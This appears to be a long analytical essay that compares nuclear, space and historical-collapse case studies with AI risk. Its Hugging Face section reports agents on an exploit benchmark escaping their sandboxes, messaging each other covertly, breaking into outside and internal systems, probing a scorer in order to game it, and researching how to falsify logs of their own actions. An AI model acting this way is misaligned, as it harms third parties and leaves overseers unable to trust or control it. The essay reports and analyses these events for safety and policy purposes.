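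The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). In systems with what he called interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In tightly coupled systems, one failure leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but has enough slack that a cancelled lecture does little damage, while a dam has hardly any slack but only a few parts, whose interactions engineers understand. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small faults in such a system will eventually combine into an accident that its safeguards do not cover. He called these accidents normal because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

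Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Suppose a plant has two barriers, and each fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. But if 5% of each barrier's failures come from something that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 1,700 emergencies, roughly six times as often.

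Perrow also thought that such systems require contradictory things of their operators. Because the systems are tightly coupled, operators must follow procedures strictly, since there is no time to debate, but because the systems are complex, operators must also be able to improvise. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep airliners and chemical plants and make them safer.

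In the 1980s the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow considered inevitable. On American aircraft carriers, jets landed in quick succession on a crowded deck with few serious accidents, even though much of the crew was young and inexperienced. Orders normally came from the top, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and officers praised people who admitted mistakes.

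In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces, which had strong reasons to be careful. He found many near misses, including false alarms, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. An aircraft carrier's crew can repeat the same operation thousands of times and learn from small errors. This is much harder for an AI company, because its technology changes every few months.

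But Perrow's theory is difficult to test, because a complex plant with a clean record may be safe or just lucky. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has denied that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and survived. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The company might have prevented the accident by passing on what it already knew, however complex the plant was.

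### Chernobyl

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began with a safety test. If the plant lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need most of a minute to start powering the pumps that kept water flowing through the reactor. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until then.

Operators at Chernobyl began reducing the reactor's power for a safety test early on 25 April 1986, and that afternoon they disconnected the emergency cooling system so that it would not interfere. Then the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to keep generating, which delayed the test until late evening and left it to a night shift that had had little time to prepare.

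Half an hour after midnight, during a change between control systems, the reactor's heat output dropped to about 30 megawatts. The test plan required at least 700. At low power a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and suppresses the chain reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core. Output rose only to 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test anyway. They also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have started when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test.

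This left the reactor unstable. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. At high power, the heating of the fuel slows the reaction enough to outweigh this effect, but at low power it does not.

At 1.23 a.m. the operators at Chernobyl shut off steam to the turbine. The pumps it was powering slowed down with it, and more of the cooling water began to boil. About 36 seconds later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core. Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and below the graphite was a column of water. The descending graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core, so for the first few seconds the shutdown made the reaction there stronger.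 Power surged far beyond the reactor's limit, and explosions tore it apart. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer range from a few thousand to many times that.

Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on reckless operators who ignored the rules, and at first the safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely agreed. In 1992 the advisers withdrew that account, which some people still repeat. They found that the rules had allowed some of the supposed violations, including the blocked shutdown, and that the missing emergency cooling had not affected the outcome. They gave much more weight to the reactor's design and the secrecy around it. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl, and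 the operators did not know that the shutdown button could be dangerous.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and uses Chernobyl as a cautionary example. Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons a reactor is hard to control: it can change faster than people can react, the margin between working and exploding is narrow, the process feeds on itself, and complications such as xenon make it hard to predict.

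The margin is narrow because most neutrons emerge the instant a nucleus splits, and only about 0.65% of those from uranium-235 arrive seconds later. As long as the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons to keep going, its power changes slowly enough to control. If the immediate neutrons are enough by themselves, power grows explosively. For example, if each fission's immediate neutrons caused 1.01 further fissions and each round took a thousandth of a second, power would grow about 21,000-fold in one second (1.01<sup>1000</sup>).

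Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI has all four of these problems and two more. Engineers may be unable to repair a superhuman system after releasing it, just as they cannot retrieve a faulty space probe, and the system may search for weaknesses in the defences against it, as a hacker would. They add that the Soviet engineers at least understood how a reactor works, whereas AI developers cannot explain in detail what produces their systems' behaviour.

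This last comparison is the most persuasive because it concerns something known about AI today, while the others depend on a forecast. Physicists could measure the threshold at which a reactor runs away, but nobody has shown that AI has a similar threshold or how close it might be. Hundreds of reactors have also run for decades with equally narrow margins. In most designs outside the Soviet Union, boiling slows the reaction, so the process that destroyed Chernobyl tends to correct itself. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that engineers needed decades and several damaged cores to learn this, and that there may be no second attempt with a superhuman AI. But that reply holds only if the first serious failure would be fatal, and Chernobyl is not evidence that it would be.

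### Challenger and Slotin

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below about 12°C, and the forecast was around freezing. NASA managers attacked the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch.

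Part of the trouble was a selection effect. The discussion concentrated on earlier flights with damaged seals, and among those flights temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission that investigated the accident included the flights with undamaged seals as well, and found that all four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of the other twenty.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to see a warning sign as routine. The booster seals had been showing damage for years, and each time a shuttle came home safely, they became a little more willing to accept it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and she rejected the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Perrow blamed managers more directly, and he did not consider Challenger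 a normal accident, since a known weakness in a single part had caused it. On Perrow's reading, an AI company should protect objecting engineers from managers with a deadline. If Vaughan is right, that will not be enough, because the engineers may have got used to the problem too.

On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction by lowering a shell of beryllium over it, which reflected neutrons back into the metal. He held the shell open with a screwdriver, without the spacers that would have stopped it from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped. Slotin knocked it away at once, but he had received a fatal dose of radiation and died nine days later. An accident with the same core had killed his colleague Harry Daghlian the year before. Slotin was under no pressure from managers, knew the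 danger and was one of the most experienced people in the world at this experiment, but he had got away with doing it this way many times. After the accident, Los Alamos banned such work by hand and moved it to remotely controlled machines.

A Homeland Security Newswire article, in a section headed "demon core" after the nickname of Slotin's plutonium, doubts that regulation or international cooperation would do much for AI safety. Its reason is that nuclear accidents happened even though governments controlled the technology from the start. This does not follow, because a rule can prevent many accidents without preventing all of them. Slotin's death doesn't show that rules fail either, since his laboratory had not yet made the one that would have saved him.

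Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They list Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger as organisational accidents, and warn that AI developers without a strong safety culture could also cause a catastrophe by accident. A company might leak a dangerous system or suppress its staff's concerns. They recommend internal and external audits, several layers of defence and excellent information security. The advice is sensible, but the word "organisational" covers very different failures. An auditor could easily have noticed Slotin's screwdriver, but would have missed the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods without knowing something even the operators had not heard of. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat "rogue AIs" as a separate source of risk with more technical remedies, although organisational failures and rogue AI occurred together in the summer of 2026.

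### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. To prepare it, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

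On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

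Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, although early accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

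METR's evidence has limits. Its researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI traces the trouble to May. Its agents shared a software store, which OpenAI provided so they could install packages without internet access. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking for it, and other agents began leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had used the store to get online, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After the store broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed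 the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

By then they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI's investigation also found that in some training runs models received rewards after using methods nobody intended, which may have made them more likely to use such methods again.

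Much of this fits Perrow's theory. The store was a safeguard, but the agents used it both to meet and to get out. Because they all shared it, one weakness undid the separation between them. But the missed alarms look more like Davis-Besse, where people saw a milder form of the problem and did not follow it up.

Faults in a power station combine by chance, but OpenAI's agents were searching for a combination that worked, and neither theory was made for that. A barrier that looks excellent against random faults may be almost useless against a persistent search. Suppose a barrier stops 99.5% of attempts, and 1,000 agents each make one independent attempt. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99.3%, and that agent can tell the others how it did it.

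The attack became the best-known AI incident of the year, but there were many others. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Homeland Security Newswire starts from the September news that an OpenAI model had got into an Australian government healthcare portal. California's November complaint against OpenAI said that the company had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that relays NBC News. If the complaint is right, the public has been drawing its lessons from about a third of the incidents OpenAI has acknowledged. Even the full list would not give a failure rate without the number of tests that went as planned.

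### A rogue AI or a careless company?

Commentators immediately disagreed about how to interpret the incident. According to Common Dreams, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it "a quintessential warning shot". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that an AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. Others took the incident as evidence that people were losing control of their machines, and the phrase "rogue AI" became common in news coverage.

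Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that people who use them confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. In her view, the system was doing a task people had directed it to do, with access they had given it.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the "rogue" account flatters OpenAI, because a company that apologises for a machine too clever to contain is also advertising it. In her view, an ordinary firm disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, and the models escaped "because someone left the door open." She worries that lawmakers who accept the "rogue" account will choose the wrong remedy and find it hard to reverse. Her example is the rules that filled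 the web with cookie notices, which remain in place although they achieve little.

The August reports support Khlaaf on OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI had seen agents get online in May, and its staff let the June test continue after an alarm. But "left the door open" understates what the agents did. They exploited flaws nobody had known about, and when OpenAI closed one route, they soon found another. Khlaaf is right that the agents were pursuing a score people had set, but nobody had given them access to Hugging Face. METR found that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway.

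During the attack, OpenAI lost track of what the agents were doing, but it did not completely lose control of them. It could have stopped the test on 27 June, and it did contain the agents once it understood what was happening. Losing track is a smaller failure but not a reassuring one, because nobody can stop a system in time without noticing that it has gone wrong. A stuck valve also misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but only by accident, whereas METR found agents researching how to alter the records of their own actions. Some entries were false in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

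Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is a useful correction to stories about hostile machines, but the worry that Russell and others have about AI does not depend on hostility.

It is also possible to blame the company and still worry about its models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a writer who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, responds to readers who called the attack a marketing stunt. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its models and does not fully control them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed only the company. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If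 so, one company's culture cannot be the whole explanation, but the problem also sounds considerably worse.

### Do accidents produce rules?

A warning shot is a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act. When Bearman used the phrase in July, he was predicting that people would act, since nobody could yet know whether they would. The incidents at Davis-Besse and Ignalina might have been warning shots, but they did not lead to the necessary changes. Such cases are easier to spot after a disaster, because investigators don't search for them until then. Staff who receive an odd alarm do not know whether it points to a larger danger, and a company that stopped work for every odd alarm would often stop for nothing.

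Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment, and it called for fundamental changes in the nuclear industry and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and withheld new operating licences for about a year.

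In December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It grades the plants in private and announces the results to a room full of chief executives, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can raise the cost of insurance too. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990, although some of that drop was due to the regulator's new requirements.

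The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In response to the accident, countries adopted treaties within five months on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. They could move so fast partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on the subject. Engineers also altered the remaining RBMK reactors so that the control rods worked faster and no longer increased the reaction when first inserted.

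| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Hugging Face attack, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Presidential commission, which reported in seven months | Soviet account to the IAEA in four months; major revision in 1992 | OpenAI's own report and METR's short independent one, both within seven weeks |
| Government action | New requirements from an existing regulator | Two treaties in five months; changes to reactors | Hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress |
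| Industry body | INPO, within nine months | World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989 | Talks about a standards body |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI policymakers, who had had less than five months to respond. At the same point in 1979, Kemeny had not reported and INPO did not exist. But the United States already had a nuclear regulator that could refuse a licence, while the AI policymakers had nothing comparable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that the public learned of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she explains that policy had concentrated on testing models before release and overlooked what companies do with them internally. She suggests borrowing from the oversight of biology laboratories, banks and chemical plants, where what happens inside is part of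 the danger.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the AI companies "hostages of one another" and recommends that they learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The phrase echoes *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that in September the three companies were discussing a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the same article, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that accidents with any new technology are unavoidable and that companies should report them openly. Perrow also thought that accidents with some technologies were unavoidable, but he concluded that people should stop using those technologies.

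INPO had advantages that a similar body for AI would lack. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor, and each knew that another meltdown anywhere might close its own plants. An AI company, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival has an accident. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel". INPO also needed the regulator's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner's senior managers left only after the regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

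Investigation and punishment can also interfere with each other. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that air accident investigators try to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. METR wants something similar for AI. The Decoder reports that it has called for companies to log incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. METR admits that while editing its report on the attack, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley said that a company should pay for the damage its AI causes (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason not to disclose them, so it works better if companies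 have to report incidents.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act. Klonick criticises the kill switch as a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, and the alarm of 27 June supports her criticism, since OpenAI could have stopped the test and chose not to. But she says the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which she wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House Democrat was still rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, at the start of December to expand incident reporting.

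MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a third bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. Federal testing was still voluntary. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review tied to release would probably not have covered it.

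## Civilisations said to have destroyed themselves

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl unfolded within hours, but some warnings about AI draw on ruin that takes generations. These warnings often mix two stories. In one, a society, such as the people of Easter Island, destroys the resources it lives on and collapses. In the other, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle that power, and must get through a dangerous period or perish. Archaeologists can check what happened on Easter Island, but nobody can check the story about humanity in the same way because the dangerous period, if there is one, isn't over.

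### Diamond's Easter Island

The American scientist Jared Diamond tells the best-known version of the island's story in *Easter's End* (1995). Polynesian settlers found the island, which its people call Rapa Nui, covered in forest that included a giant palm. In Diamond's account they cleared land for gardens and felled trees for firewood, canoes and the sleds on which they dragged their enormous stone statues. Rats that had come with them ate the palm nuts. Pollen in the island's sediments is very good evidence that the forest disappeared. Without big trees the islanders could not build seagoing canoes, and porpoise bones vanish from their rubbish heaps around 1500. The soil eroded and harvests shrank. Diamond believes that hunger, war and cannibalism followed, and that from about 1700 the population fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size.

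Diamond called the island "Earth writ small", because people today cannot leave their planet either. His explanation of why nobody stopped cutting down the trees is the part of his account that applies most easily to other warnings. He argued that the forest shrank so slowly that hardly anyone would have noticed the change from one year to the next, and that the chiefs, officials and carvers whose positions depended on felling would have overruled anyone who did. He was hopeful because modern people, unlike the islanders, can learn from the histories of other ruined societies, though this helps only if those histories are true.

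The story was told more confidently over time. Kloor's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* quotes a 2003 lecture in which Diamond said that an epidemic of cannibalism had left 90% of the islanders dead. In his 2005 book *Collapse*, Diamond called the island's history "as close as we can get to a 'pure' ecological collapse".

### The evidence against a crash

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have been Diamond's most persistent critics. Hunt challenged the account in 2006, and he and Lipo then wrote *The Statues That Walked* (reviewed in Golitko 2011). They blame rats for much more of the forest loss than Diamond does. They also argue that the islanders "walked" the statues upright from the quarry instead of dragging them on timber, and according to RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*, they demonstrated that this can work. If they are right, statue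 building need not have used up the trees.

Diamond replied in 2011 that most other Polynesian islands also had rats but kept their forests. SourceWatch's *Easter Island (parable) arguments* records this exchange, the answer that every island is different, and the point that surviving stumps prove people cut trees down. Neither side denies that the forest disappeared or that people contributed to its loss, but they disagree about whether the population crashed as a result.

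Researchers have counted radiocarbon dates to test whether Rapa Nui's population collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, from 2020, reports declines lasting several generations and classes them as demographic collapses. A year later, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* attributed such declines to sampling error and to quirks in converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years. None of the models it fitted supported a collapse before 1722, but there were too few dates to tell the models apart, so the radiocarbon evidence is weak support for either side.

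Two studies in 2024 used different evidence. One of them, *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo), estimated how many people the island's rock gardens could have fed. The islanders made these gardens by covering their poor soil with broken rock, which keeps in moisture and adds nutrients. The team trained software to recognise the gardens in infrared satellite images and found 0.76 square kilometres of them. An earlier survey had put the total between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, but it had mistaken some roads and lava flows for gardens. From sweet potato yields, the team calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, whereas the earlier figures had allowed for more than 16,000.

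That calculation appears to contain an error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population figures are based on 760. With 76 hectares, the same method gives at most about 390 people, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 that early European visitors' reports suggest. Either the area is wrong, or most of the islanders' food came from elsewhere and the gardens didn't limit the population. Modern building may also have destroyed some gardens. The survey still removes one reason to believe the population was huge, without proving that it was small.

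The genetic evidence is stronger. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains had reached French collections by 1935. Members of a small population share many recent ancestors, which leaves statistical links between genetic variants that fade over the generations. The team used these links to estimate how the number of people having children had changed. That number was lowest around settlement and then rose steadily.

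They also simulated histories in which the population crashed in the 1600s. Those in which only 10% to 50% of people survived did not fit the genomes. That range includes the crash Diamond described, in which 10% to 25% survived, but a milder decline could have escaped detection. The team notes that the genomes contain no information about damage to the island's ecology.

The islanders did suffer a catastrophe later, but it came from outside. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders took a third of them. Few returned, and after a smallpox outbreak only about 110 people were left.

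So the island remains a good example of people destroying something they could not replace, but it no longer shows that such destruction leads to collapse. Some of Diamond's critics go too far the other way. RealKM's article quotes praise for the islanders' "masterful environmental management", but the island lost its forest and every native land bird. Kloor, who cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's description of Diamond as "a man with a message", accepts that the message may be right even though Easter Island doesn't support it.

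### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, blames domination for the fall of societies. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers 324 states and empires that fell apart. According to *Cursed by inequality* (2025), the Fairness Foundation's outline of a talk he gave in London, Kemp holds that people lived for most of their history in fluid, egalitarian groups that stopped anyone from ruling permanently. That began to change about 12,000 years ago, when people came to depend on things others could seize, such as stored grain, which let a few dominate the rest. Kemp calls the resulting hierarchies Goliaths. He argues that their elites captured the state and took more and more for themselves, which weakened these societies until they could not withstand shocks that fairer ones might have survived.

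A list of fallen states cannot by itself show that inequality caused their collapse, because most large states were also unequal while they flourished. A better test would be whether more equal states lasted longer under similar pressures, but this is hard to do because historians have to infer ancient inequality from graves and house sizes.

Kemp applies the theory to AI. In an interview in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he describes "agents of doom", large organisations that create global risks and cover them up while competing for profit and power. He says they produce nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. According to the notes to an El Podcast interview, he treats data as a modern resource to loot and AI as an accelerant.

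Kemp is right that a handful of companies build frontier AI, and the previous summer's incidents gave outsiders reason to doubt how much those companies disclose. But the ancient elites in his history weakened their states by impoverishing the people those states depended on, whereas an AI company that lost control of a system could endanger everybody without impoverishing anyone first. His cases are therefore more relevant to the fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power than to the fear that people will lose control of it.

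### From one region to the whole world

In the past, people could often survive a collapse by leaving. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes a famine that drove an entire society to move. Residents of Cowboy Wash left most of their belongings behind when they moved away. At Castle Rock Pueblo, at least 40 people died in a battle that ended the settlement. In the Paris Basin, forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, a sign that farmers had abandoned their fields. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* links this to a wider decline across northern Europe, after which newcomers took over the land in the basin.

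Kemp argues that many people did better once their rulers had gone. The Tyee (2025), reviewing his book, mentions its "oddly happy" dark ages. He does not expect people to fare as well in the next collapse. An extract from his epilogue in *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025) cites around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads. Moving to the next valley, which could help a farmer escape a tax collector, would not protect anyone from those weapons.

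Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, presents his book as a search for rules of collapse that still hold in a global society. Some may hold. For example, a government that has lost its people's trust will probably handle a crisis badly in any century. But how often regions collapsed in the past is almost no guide to how likely a global collapse is, because that depends on whether regions would collapse at the same time.

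Suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a shock that brings down every region at once, and each region's total risk is still 10%, the chance that all ten collapse is just over 1%, about a hundred million times higher. A historian who studied only one region could not tell the two cases apart. Whether one AI failure could affect every region depends on how widely people use the same systems and how quickly they could disconnect them, neither of which historians can learn from the ruins of old cities.

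### Technological adolescence

Kemp insists that small groups create the great dangers, not humanity or human nature. The other story treats humanity as a single person growing up. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets where intelligent beings discover science and suddenly gain the power to change their world. Some of them set limits on what anyone may do and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan also called this stage "technological adolescence".

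In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the Trinity test and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the century after he wrote at about one in six. He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei borrowed Sagan's phrase for an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His timetable is far shorter than Ord's. He wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help, so the critical part of adolescence would fall within a few years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

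The metaphor assumes that civilisations usually survive their dangerous stage. We know that human adolescence ends, and that nearly all teenagers survive it, because billions of people have been through it, but nobody has seen a technological civilisation reach adulthood or fail to. Sagan understood this and hoped that a radio signal from another civilisation would show that one had succeeded, but no confirmed signal has arrived. The metaphor also makes the danger look like a stage that, like adolescence, nobody can postpone. Companies can decide to build AI more slowly, as Amodei himself urged that September.

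### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, and they cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

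In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the energy of a nuclear bomb with glass, some metal and an electric current. Real nuclear weapons required the huge plants of the Manhattan Project, but in 1933 nobody knew that a bomb would be so difficult to make. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

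The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's guesses that governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. If they failed, factions might fight with the new weapons until nobody could put together another bomb from the ruins.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is much like the present world, there is little ability to police people before they act or to make decisions globally, and people have many different motives, some of them destructive. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, individuals would be too dangerous. Bostrom also considers weapons that would reward whichever state struck first, and profitable activities whose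 harm falls on everyone else. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true. A shorter version of the argument in the magazine Aeon calls it an open question, but argues that it is unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

That seems right, but the easy nukes example shows only that nuclear weapons could have been much easier to build, and that people in 1933 had done nothing to earn the luck that they weren't. It doesn't show how many black balls remain in the urn, or whether any do. By Bostrom's own definition, a ball's colour depends on the world that receives the invention, so the urn is also misleading in suggesting that each ball has a fixed colour and that anyone who keeps drawing must eventually pull out a black one. A cheap method of making a virus might be black today and grey in a world with excellent vaccines, which are themselves inventions.

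The remedy could also be dangerous. Stopping every possible bomber before he acts would require more surveillance than any government has managed. Anyone persuaded by Kemp would ask who controls that surveillance, since a world authority with that much power would be the largest Goliath.

### Thorstad's objection

People who tell the story of a perilous age usually conclude that making extinction even slightly less likely would be by far the best use of limited resources, ahead of fighting poverty or disease, because the future at stake is so vast (Harris, *Summary*). The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a higher risk of extinction tends to weaken this case rather than strengthen it.

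His simplest model has two quantities. Each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and each century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

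At a risk of 20% a century, *V* is only 4*v*. A vast future is possible, but humanity would very probably not survive long enough to reach it.

Suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century's value, *v*, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, *V*, which together equal *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but survival is worth less by the same factor.

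| Risk per century | Risk this century after removing a tenth of it | Increase in the chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
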